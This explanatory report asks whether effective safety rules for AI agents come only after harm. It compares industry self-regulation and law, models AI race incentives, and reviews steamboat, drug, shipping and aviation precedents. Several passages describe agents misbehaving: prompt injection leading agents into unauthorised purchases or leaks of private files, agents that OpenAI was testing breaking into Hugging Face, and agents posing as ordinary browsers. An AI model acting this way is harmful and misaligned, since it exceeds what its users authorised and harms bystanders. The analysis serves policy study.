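# Do safety rules for AI agents come only after harm? Industry self-regulation and external regulation compared

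## What counts as a safety rule for an AI agent, and who can make one?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot that only writes answers, an agent can send an email, run code or pay a bill. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents and found that 24 were released or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025. Companies, legislators and researchers disagree about what safety rules agents need, who should write them, and whether anyone will write rules that work before agents have done serious harm.

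In this dispute, a safety rule sets requirements for how people build, test, release or supervise an agent, in order to prevent harm to the user or anyone else. It may be legally binding or only a promise. A requirement that online shops admit every company's agents on equal terms is not a safety rule, because its purpose is to protect competition.

### Why an agent's mistakes differ from a chatbot's

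NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's technical standards agency, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools to act with. The notice covers only systems whose actions make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", which excludes ordinary chatbots. Staufer and colleagues included a system in their catalogue only if it could work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own toward a broad goal, change things on a computer, and handle vague instructions across different tasks.

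Staufer and colleagues drew partly on *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), which lists four properties of agents. These are autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much the system can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. The paper uses them to profile systems ranging from a Waymo driverless car to a language model with tools. The profiles are a sensible way to describe systems, but they are awkward for a rule-writer, who has to say which products the rule covers. A single chat window can now both answer questions and act on a website, and Staufer and colleagues point out that users may not foresee which request will set off a real action.

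Suppose someone gives an agent access to her email and a payment card and asks it to "book a good hotel in New York", an example request from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A chatbot would return a list, and she would notice if it were poor before paying. The agent may book a room that costs far more than she had in mind. Something similar happened on a small scale in early 2025, when OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs while working for a Washington Post columnist, according to AARP, the American association for older people.

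OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that currently requires a security check for every purchase. The user sees the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token, a stand-in card number, so that the agent never handles the real one. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over to the agent entirely, within limits on spending, category or time.

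Without an approval step, an agent's speed also becomes a problem. Staufer and colleagues found two browser agents that gave users no way to take part once a task had started, and business agents that a new email could trigger without human involvement. Such an agent can book the wrong hotel, email the wrong dates to six colleagues and cancel a train before its user has read the first receipt.

Strangers can also email her. Language models sometimes mistake text they come across while working for their user's instructions, and attackers exploit this by planting instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that a bad actor could use it to trigger unauthorised purchases or extract confidential information. An agent can cause harm directly, whereas harm from a chatbot usually passes through a person who acts on what it wrote.

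An agent can also affect people who never agreed to use one, such as the colleagues with the wrong dates, the hotel with a booking nobody wanted, or a friend whose address the agent forwarded. They may not know that they are dealing with an agent. For 21 of the 30 agents in the Index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. This matters for the choice of rule-maker because a company has a reason to look after customers, who can cancel their subscriptions, but bystanders can't put that pressure on it.

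### The range of rule-makers

Self-regulation means rules that a company or an industry sets and enforces for itself without being legally required to. External regulation means rules that a law or a public agency sets and backs with legal penalties. Several arrangements lie between them.

| Source of the rule | Who writes it | Who checks it | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own policy | The company | The company | The company, if it chooses |
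| A joint industry code | Competing companies together | Usually the members | The group, by criticism or expulsion |
| A standards body | Committees of engineers, firms and officials | Auditors or certifiers, where a buyer wants them | Nobody, unless a law, contract or insurer requires the standard |
| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body under a government agency | The industry body, with the agency watching it | The industry body; the agency can overrule it |
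| A statute or agency rule | A legislature or agency | Inspectors, or auditors whom the law appoints | The agency or a court |
| Liability in court | Judges, case by case, from general duties | The two sides, who gather evidence after the injury | The court, through damages |

The top row already has plenty of examples. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) sets out rules for when the company's personal agents, called dots, may act, and a separate check before they do. OpenAI is a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models, so its rules reach many people, but they are still rules the company sets for itself.

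Real cases do not always fit one row. In January 2026, Singapore's government published guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists its advice, which includes limits on what an agent can reach and checkpoints where a human must approve. A government wrote the guidance, but compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, so in practice it works like a standard. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would combine several rows. Companies offering shopping agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. NIST would choose or develop the technical standards, and a certificate from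 a recognised private body would create a presumption that the company complies.

Businesses whose websites agents use also make rules. Constantin reports that United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. Blocking is crude, but it needs no legislation. It works only if the website can recognise an agent, and six of the 30 agents in the Index identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would.

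A weak rule from one rule-maker can also do damage by keeping out a stronger rule from another. An industry may regulate itself just enough that a campaign for legislation is no longer worthwhile, which political economists call forestalling. In the United States, a federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption.

### What the law already covers

General law still applies when someone uses an AI system, so the common description of AI as unregulated is only partly true. California law makes every person responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Since January 2026, the state's Civil Code section 1714.46 has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from claiming in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still contest causation,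 foreseeability and their share of the fault.

Federal law applies as well. The law firm Spencer Fane says the FTC is applying its 1983 deception test to AI systems, under which a practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer. Judges are using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, in disputes over AI agents, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. PYMNTS also covered an analysis by lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, who expect courts to turn to agency law, the long-established law on people who act for others.

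Those who want to repeal newer AI laws argue, according to Lawfare, that existing consumer protection law already covers many of the harms, perhaps the most worrying ones. The hotel booking is a fair test of this argument. Rules exist on unauthorised card payments and on undoing a contract, but Davis Wright Tremaine find that they "do not map neatly onto autonomous conduct". The user authorised the agent but did not authorise that room. Warner's bill does not settle who bears the loss either.

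A more basic limit of general law is that it gives developers little instruction in advance. The duty of "ordinary care" applies before any harm occurs, but it does not specify whether an agent must stop and ask before it spends $400. A court may eventually decide that, but only after somebody has lost the money and sued, so much of what the duty requires for agents is settled after harm.

### Four tests of an effective rule

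A rule is effective if it passes four tests:

1. It covers the firms that matter.
2. It changes what they do.
3. Someone independent of them checks.
4. Breach has a cost.

A safety rule for AI agents probably has to cover both the companies that develop the underlying models and the firms that build agents with them. Almost all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which suggests that rules binding three companies would cover the models behind most agents. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the tools, memory and permissions that other firms add, and those firms often leave part of the safety work to their customers.

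OpenAI's payment check does well on the second test because the token comes after the user's approval. It does poorly on the first because it covers only one company's agents and OpenAI already expects to relax it. At the end of 2025, company policies more broadly were weakest on independent checking. Staufer and colleagues found references to a safety framework for 15 of the 30 agents in the Index, but documented third-party testing for only three. They conclude that voluntary reporting looks insufficient. However, they read public documents and ran no tests of their own, so they could not distinguish a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing from one that does not test.

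### Three triggers, two clocks and the claim

"Harm" is too vague a term for judging whether rules come only after it, so it helps to divide incidents into near misses, limited harm and disasters. An incident is an event in which an agent caused harm or took a serious unauthorised action. A near miss could have caused serious harm but did not, as when an agent prepares a transfer to a fraudster and the user catches it on the approval screen. Limited harm is real damage that someone can repair or pay for. Examples are the eggs and, on a much larger scale, the break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026. A disaster means many deaths, or losses too large or too lasting to repair or compensate. Any of the three can become a focusing event, which is a sudden and visible harm, or a scare close to one, that draws public and political attention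 to a problem. Disasters do so most reliably.

Timing has to be measured in two ways. The first is the time from a technology's arrival to the first effective rule for it. For agents of the present kind, this interval had run for about three years at most by December 2026. The second, the harm-to-rule interval, is the time from a harmful event to the adoption of a rule that addresses it. An industry that went decades without rules and then adopted one within months of a catastrophe would have a short harm-to-rule interval despite a very long first interval.

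The time between an incident and the response to it is also easy to misread. Warner released a draft of his bill on June 29, before Hugging Face announced anything. He introduced the bill on the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in, and he cited the incident, which made the bill look like a very fast response. The bill also doesn't count as a rule unless it becomes law.

The claim under test is that effective safety rules for AI agents will come only after agents have done harm. In its bleakest form, the harm must be a disaster. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that the chief executive of a leading AI company expects no effective government intervention before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive considers this the best case, because the alternative is a later and perhaps irreversible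 catastrophe. Russell had earlier told the broadcaster NDTV much the same. This is a second-hand account of one unnamed person's view, so it is better evidence of the mood inside the industry than of what governments will do. Some legislators are trying to act before a disaster, and Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026) reports a push for AI rules by House members of both parties.

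An effective rule would count against the claim if it was in force before agents had done the kind of harm it addresses, or if it followed only a near miss. A rule that followed limited harm would refute the version that says rules come only after disaster, but not the broader version that says they come only after harm. Precedents from other industries help indicate how likely each case is. Singapore's guidance came six months before the Hugging Face break-in, but it refutes neither version because it is voluntary and so fails the fourth test.

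Either side can define harms and rules in a way that favors its own answer. If every small loss counts as harm, the claim that safety rules come only after harm cannot be disproved, because any law a legislature might now pass on shopping agents would come after the egg incident. A harm should count only if it plausibly affected whether, when or how someone wrote the rule. Defenders of the claim can also dismiss each early rule as ineffective simply because it was early, so the four tests don't mention dates. The choice of cases matters as much as these definitions. Anyone who starts from a list of disasters and looks for the rules that followed will find the claim confirmed nearly every time, because the list leaves out the disasters that earlier rules prevented.

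## Why do safety rules so often wait for harm?

Even a careful company can turn down a worthwhile precaution if it counts only its own losses and leaves out those that fall on other people, which economists call external costs. Suppose a measure costs a firm $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 3% to 0.5%. The expected loss falls from $15 million a year to $2.5 million, so society gains $12.5 million, which is more than the measure costs. But if the firm would bear only 40% of the damage, its own gain is $5 million, and it declines to spend the $10 million.

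Suppose an accident somewhere in the industry leads the firm to raise its estimate of the yearly risk from 3% to 8%. The measure still removes five-sixths of the risk, so it reduces the expected loss by $33.3 million, of which the firm's share is $13.3 million. The firm now adopts the measure, even though the actual risk hasn't changed.

A jump of that size after one event can be rational. Before the accident, the firm might have seen a five-in-eight chance that such an accident was impossible and a three-in-eight chance that the risk was 8% a year, which averages out at 3%. One accident rules out the first possibility and raises the estimate to 8%. Ten years without an accident would instead lower it from 3% to about 1.7%, even though a firm with a true risk of 8% has a 43% chance of getting through ten years without one. So a clean early record is weak evidence of safety, yet it makes the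 precaution seem less worth buying every year.

With these numbers, the firm adopts the measure only if it believes the risk is above 6%. A legislator who counted everyone's losses would want it at any risk above 2.4%. Between 2.4% and 6%, a binding rule would do good and no firm would adopt the measure voluntarily. But years without harm also lower the legislator's estimate of the risk, and at 1.7% the legislator wouldn't require the measure either.

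The arithmetic doesn't strictly require an accident. If a court were certain to charge the firm 80% of the damage, the firm would break even at the original 3% estimate. A near miss could raise the estimate as much as an accident would, but only for those who hear about it, and the firm that had the near miss may prefer to keep quiet.

### A careful firm against a careless rival

Competition adds a second reason to wait. Suppose two firms are building the same kind of agent, and each can be careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both are fast, each earns 1. If only one is fast, it earns 4 and the careful firm earns 0, because customers go to whichever firm releases its agent first. The table shows one firm's earnings.

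| The firm's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Fast | 4 | 1 |
| Fast, with a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |

Going fast earns a firm more whatever its rival does, 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful and 1 instead of 0 if the rival goes fast. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms may go fast even if they sincerely want a careful industry and say so publicly.

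With a penalty of 2 for being fast, each firm now does better by being careful. It earns 3 instead of 2 if its rival is careful, and 0 instead of −1 if its rival is fast. Both firms therefore choose to be careful and earn 3 each, and neither is ever penalized. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect, provided it applies to both firms. If it applies to only one, that firm becomes careful and earns nothing, while its rival stays fast and earns 4. One test of an effective rule is therefore whether it covers the firms that matter.

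An accident can have the same effect as the penalty if it convinces both firms that going fast will lower their payoff by 2 more than they had thought. This requires the loss to fall on the firm that went fast. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the opposite case, a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) in which a catastrophe would hit every firm no matter who caused it. Standard investment theory recommends delay when a mistake would be expensive, because a firm that waits avoids the mistake. In this model, waiting doesn't protect a firm from the catastrophe, so the danger, however large, doesn't affect its choice between moving now and moving later. The assumption is extreme, since a firm's own haste normally adds to the total risk, but it explains how people can race towards an outcome they all fear.

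### What the models of AI races add

Much of the later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. In the version in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each competitor picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety means slower development, the fastest competitor wins, and an unsafe winner risks disaster for everyone. A term called enmity measures how much a competitor minds losing. When enmity is zero, a rival's safe victory is as good as one's own, so nobody gains by reducing safety. When it is one, the losers get nothing even if no disaster occurs. The pressure to reduce safety therefore depends on how the prize is divided, which the two-firm table takes as given.

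This explanation also depends on safety work slowing development. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that companies will invest less in responsible development when they race, assuming that such spending adds less speed than other spending, even if it adds some. Where a precaution also makes the product work better, a firm has little to gain by dropping it. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, then examines when unsafe development harms social welfare, so it does not treat a race as automatically bad for the public.

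*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave as these models assume by having 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up on how frontier language models play the same race, points out that the unsafe choice beats the safe one in every single round, and that its only drawback is the accumulated risk, which takes effect later.

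Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people play more safely, and that a person's general taste for risk would show in their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players facing a 90% maximum were about as unsafe as those facing 60%. The rival's previous move did predict an unsafe choice. In the fullest version of the analysis, a player who was level in the race and had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of turning unsafe if the rival had just played unsafe.

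The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who fell behind took more risks, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 in the other). All of these patterns come from exploratory analyses run after the planned tests failed, and the participants were not running AI companies. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that the threat of a large future loss will be enough to slow a firm racing its competitors.

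The most detailed recent model is in economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which follows three companies from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the companies race and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research. The rule also lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

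The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example, not a forecast, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets how strongly the companies compete in the model so that they race at the speed in that example. Because the model assumes a race, it can't show that companies are racing, only how much a shared limit might matter if they were.

Gan also separates the two causes described above, the contest with rivals and the external costs. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 69% of the gap if it is 25%. These shares depend on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the high-risk case and 44% in the low-risk case. It is therefore unclear whether making companies pay for harm would reduce the risk more than limiting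 the race, because the answer depends on a level of risk that nobody has measured.

If a single company in Gan's model regulates itself by adopting the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Each company races harder as more companies join. Gan describes one way to reach the coordinated pace without a regulator. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow down. Real open releases fall well short of this because they come late and leave things out.

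### Why legislators wait as well

A legislature could impose the penalty in the two-firm game before anyone gets hurt. It often doesn't, partly because the firms that would pay for a rule organise earlier than the people it would save. Before a harm, the firms know the rule would affect them and already employ lawyers and lobbyists. The people it would save don't know they will be harmed, so researchers and a few campaign groups have to make the case for them. After a harm, there are identifiable victims with families and lawyers, and campaigners can point to a well-known example.

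Public attention follows a similar pattern. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, a problem exists and alarms some experts, but the public takes little notice. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that the problem can be fixed quickly. In the third, people realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. In the fourth, interest declines, often because another issue has come up. In the last, the problem gets little attention, though interest occasionally revives. Downs thought that conditions are usually far worse in the first stage than by the time the public becomes interested. If he was right, public pressure may not produce rules early.

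He thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and lack lasting excitement. Everyday errors by AI agents fit this description fairly well. Most users get a convenient service, a few people lose money or privacy, and an error such as a wrongly booked hotel is too dull to hold television viewers' attention.

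Downs relied on his own impressions, which others later tested. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) counted 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of an agency. Activity peaked during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. It then fell, but in five policy areas where the comparison was possible, it was still 66% higher on average after the peak decade than before. Changes to organisations are a rough stand-in for changes to rules, because an agency can move to another department and carry on as before. But if the pattern holds for rules, the first harm matters more than later ones, because it leaves behind an office whose job is to keep working on the problem.

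Attention to a problem also leads to rules more readily when a proposal is already available. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policy moves when three "streams" meet, which Signé's *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes as a recognised problem, a workable solution and a favourable political climate. The streams meet during short "policy windows". Successful advocates prepare for these and, in Kingdon's words, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act looks like an example, since he had already released a draft when the Hugging Face break-in became news.

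Kingdon's theory only partly supports the claim that rules must wait for harm. An accident can open a policy window, but so can an election, a shift in public mood or the work of a persistent advocate. An open window also does not guarantee a law. Signé describes later research that separates getting an issue onto the agenda from getting a proposal adopted, which vetoes and party numbers can still prevent.

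### Which harms focus attention

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster*, the fullest study of the events that open policy windows, compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and asks why some changed public policy and others did not. These "focusing events" work differently from one policy area to another, according to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*. According to Signé, Birkland found in 1998 that they do not open windows automatically. They are more likely to do so if the public already cares about the subject, the cause and the damage are clear, and organised groups are ready to use the event.

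How closely deaths or losses cluster also affects whether they prompt new rules. Kingdon found transport policy more sensitive to crises than health policy. A plane crash kills many people in one place on one day, while a poor treatment kills patients one at a time, in different hospitals, and each death has other possible causes. US steamboat laws followed boiler explosions, and US drug laws followed a mass poisoning.

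By these standards, most harm from agents would do little to focus attention. If an agent built by one firm on another firm's model forwards a private file because of an instruction hidden in a stranger's email, four parties can blame each other. Even ten thousand such cases might never be seen as a single event. The Hugging Face break-in was much more suited to focusing attention because it had a named victim and, once OpenAI had come forward, a named source.

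The kind of harm may also affect whether legislators pay attention. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI led legislators' attention only when people discussed its economic side, not its ethical implications. An agent that empties bank accounts might therefore prompt Congress to act sooner than one that treats people unfairly, even if the second does more damage.

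### Can reputation do the job without an accident?

Firms sometimes take care before anything has gone wrong. In the example at the start of this section, the safety measure would cost the firm $5 million a year more than it would save. That gap would close if customers paid $5 million a year more for a visibly safer product, or if the firm expected to lose another $200 million worth of business after an accident. OpenAI's approval step for purchases fits this account, since people who lose money to a shopping agent can stop using it. Some firms also adopt rules to head off legislation, but only when the threat of legislation is believable.

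The evidence is less encouraging when the damage falls on people who aren't customers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them. Little or none of the loss was therefore left to be explained by customers or business partners turning away. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) replicated this result and, in newer data, again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

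A likely reason is that pollution harms neighbours, who may never have bought anything from the polluter. The hotel with a false booking and the colleague with the wrong dates are in the same position. However, both studies cover only companies that broke the law, so they miss any that obeyed it to protect their reputations. Reputation may therefore deter more harm than can be inferred from share prices.

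Customers also have to be able to tell a careful firm from a careless one before an accident, and with AI agents they mostly can't. Staufer and colleagues found that documented third-party testing was so rare that a buyer who wanted to reward it would have had little information to judge by.

Employees know far more than outsiders about which checks a company has skipped, and they are hard to replace. According to *Strategic Preemption*, several prominent safety researchers left leading AI laboratories in 2024, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, because they worried that release schedules were taking precedence over safety. Such departures can embarrass a company, but they can also leave it with fewer people inclined to object. They put the most pressure on an employer when a visibly more careful rival is hiring, and there may be no such rival if every firm has chosen to go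 fast.

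## How soon after disasters did other industries get binding rules?

If firms and legislators tend to wait for harm before acting, it matters how long they wait after it happens. The histories of American steamboats, medicines, ocean liners and airliners are documented well enough to measure that delay. They also show what people had already proposed before each disaster, which helps in judging how much the disaster itself contributed to the rules.

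### Steamboat boilers

Early steamboat boilers tended to explode at or near the dock. The crew kept building up steam during a stop, but the pump that supplied water ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives one estimate that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

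Congress considered steamboat boiler explosions for years before it passed a law. An explosion on the Aetna killed 13 people in New York harbor in 1824, but a bill to investigate banning high-pressure boilers never left committee. After an explosion on the Helen McGregor killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. An 1832 bill for federally funded inspections failed. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but their laws covered only travel within each state and were "virtually ineffective", according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

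The Senate had already passed a new bill when the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati on April 25, 1838, killing 151 people. The House then acted, and the first federal safety regulation became law in July, about ten weeks after the explosion.

The Act was poorly designed. It required inspectors, appointed by local federal judges, to examine a boat "when called upon for that purpose", but gave them no criteria for judging a boiler. Their only income from the job was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Langlois and colleagues report that many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

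Congress replaced this arrangement for passenger boats on August 30, 1852. The new law created a federal inspection service, which licensed engineers and pilots and tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. A passenger boat that did not comply could not get its papers. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, says that seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months. That figure probably includes other kinds of accident, because the data in Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers (the Mississippi and its tributaries) in all of 1852.

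Langlois and colleagues also tested whether the laws reduced explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect. From 1853 to 1860, after the 1852 Act, the explosion rate averaged about 63% below what the earlier trend predicted. The gap was 77% in 1853 and 42% in 1860.

The same data show that steamboats were becoming safer without effective regulation. Between the late 1820s and the five years before the 1852 Act, the explosion rate fell by about four-fifths. Builders had improved the boilers, and just before 1852 a pump that could supply them with water at the dock came into wider use. Some of the improvement attributed to the Act may therefore be due to the pump.

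Some steamboat owners wanted the stronger law. Owners on the western rivers asked the government to take over the cost of inspections, and steamboat owners pressed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have solved a prisoner's dilemma, since no owner could then undercut the others by hiring unqualified engineers.

### Drugs that nobody had to test

American law had covered false labels on medicines since 1906, but a company could still sell a new drug without showing that it was safe. In June 1933, Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the 1906 law. It took five years to pass, according to *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a legislative history by Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the bill. Makers of patent medicines fought the government's power to seize a product in many places at once. Apple growers fought the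 bill's limits on pesticide residue, and publishers feared losing advertising revenue. In June 1936, the House rejected a compromise by 190 votes to 70, mainly over which agency would police advertising. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House did not act on it that year.

That autumn, the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections. The solvent, diethylene glycol, was poisonous. The company had checked the product's appearance, flavor and fragrance, but not its toxicity. Cavers puts the deaths at 73 at least and perhaps more than 90, while The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 71 adults and 34 children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered almost all the remaining stock, but only because the label called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it contained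 none.

President Roosevelt signed the new Act on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the deaths. It required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Cavers thought the disaster might well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier versions, because none of them had that requirement. The poisoning therefore clearly changed the content of the law, but its effect on the timing is less certain. Cavers wrote that there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some new law would pass, whereas Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, credits the drug crisis with pushing the bill through.

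Carpenter and Sin open their study of the Act, *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), with the usual explanation for such laws. In this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event provokes a public outcry that spurs officials to regulate. Carpenter and Sin note that scholars now commonly say new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals.

Much of Cavers' evidence fits poorly with the claim about public outcry. The press mostly ignored the bill, and five months after it became law, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. Officials may have mattered more than the public. According to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of a later book by Carpenter, FDA staff used the deaths to argue for the power to license new drugs. Opposition also continued after the deaths. In the following months, Congress gave control of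 drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, as the patent medicine makers wanted, and the apple growers won a new way to challenge regulations in court.

The next big change followed the thalidomide disaster. The sedative harmed more than 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe and Australia, according to the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian research organization. The FDA had never approved the drug, and its manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961. Congress amended the drug law 11 months later, in October 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill before Congress, which had grown out of his hearings on drug prices. Under the 1938 Act, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA refused it, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Dying for Regulatory Reform* explains. After 1962, the company needed the FDA's approval and had to show that the drug worked.

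People disagree about whether this was a good rule. The Cato Institute argues that thalidomide's problem was safety, which the 1938 Act already covered, and that requiring proof of effectiveness has caused deaths by keeping useful drugs off the market. It also points out that the FDA learned of the birth defects at the same time as the public, which weakens the popular story that the agency's experts detected the danger in advance. But the 1938 Act may still have helped, because thalidomide was under review when the news arrived and could already have been on sale if no review had been required.

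The Act's biggest limit was that it covered only the United States. In late 2022, 85 years after the American poisoning, cough syrups contaminated with diethylene glycol and a related chemical killed more than 300 children in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia, according to *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines*.

### The Titanic and the sleeping radio operators

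Congress made its first rule on ship radio after a rescue, two years before the sinking of the Titanic, which appears in most accounts of regulation by disaster. In January 1909, the liner Republic collided with another ship in fog off Nantucket. Her radio operator called for help, and other vessels took about 1,650 people off the two ships. Only six people were reported lost (Howeth, 1963, *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*). In June 1910, Congress required ocean-going ships with 50 or more passengers to carry a radio and a skilled operator.

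Radio companies supported this bill, which would bring them business without regulating their conduct. They had opposed broader controls on who could transmit and when. Howeth thinks the 1910 Act reassured the public and so reduced the pressure on Congress to pass those controls, which may have delayed them.

In November 1911, the steamer Prinz Joachim hit a reef in the Bahamas at 3:45 in the morning. Six shore stations answered its radio call, but no ships did. Passengers learned that many ships had only one radio operator, who usually slept from 1:30 to 6. One passenger, former presidential candidate William Jennings Bryan, pressed Congress for an amendment.

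Congress was studying that amendment when the Titanic sank on April 15, 1912. Howeth puts the death toll at over 1,517, and Encyclopedia Titanica puts it at 1,502. By Howeth's account, the Californian was no more than 20 miles away, but its only radio operator had switched off his set after 16 hours on duty. Senators opened hearings four days after the sinking, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2023). On July 23, Congress required two operators and a backup power supply.

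The Radio Act followed on August 13. It required stations and operators to hold licenses and gave distress calls absolute priority. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *August 1912*, a US government history page, attributes the law to the Titanic disaster. Howeth rejects that account because the bill had been reported out of committee before the ship sank. The United States had also just ratified an international radio treaty that required such legislation. The Senate had ignored the treaty for years and took it up again only after the other members withdrew the American invitation to their next conference. Howeth accepts, however, that the disaster made the bill's passage certain.

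International rules took much longer. Governments agreed on the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea in 1914 (Library of Congress, 2024), but the First World War kept it from taking effect. They agreed on a replacement in 1929, which came into force in 1933, nearly 21 years after the Titanic sank.

### Collisions in the air

Air traffic in the United States more than doubled in the decade after the Second World War, and the control system did not keep up. The country had 65 midair collisions between 1950 and 1955, according to the FAA (2022), the aviation safety agency that Congress later created in response. A House subcommittee opened hearings on air traffic control and other aviation problems on June 25, 1956. Five days later, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both crews were flying under visual rules, which made pilots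 responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft.

Before a new law passed, the budget for airway facilities rose from $16 million in fiscal 1956 to $75 million in fiscal 1957. In May 1957, the presidential adviser Edward Curtis warned of "a crisis in the making" and recommended an independent aviation agency. Congress set up a temporary board that August and said it wanted a plan for a permanent agency by January 1959.

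Then two military jets hit airliners within a month. The first collision, near Las Vegas on April 21, 1958, killed 49 people, and the second, over Maryland on May 20, killed 12. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for the new agency on May 21, and President Eisenhower signed it on August 23. FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* calls the Grand Canyon crash a major factor in the agency's creation. FAA's *A Historical Perspective* emphasizes the whole series of collisions and the imminent arrival of passenger jets, an explanation that fits the dates better.

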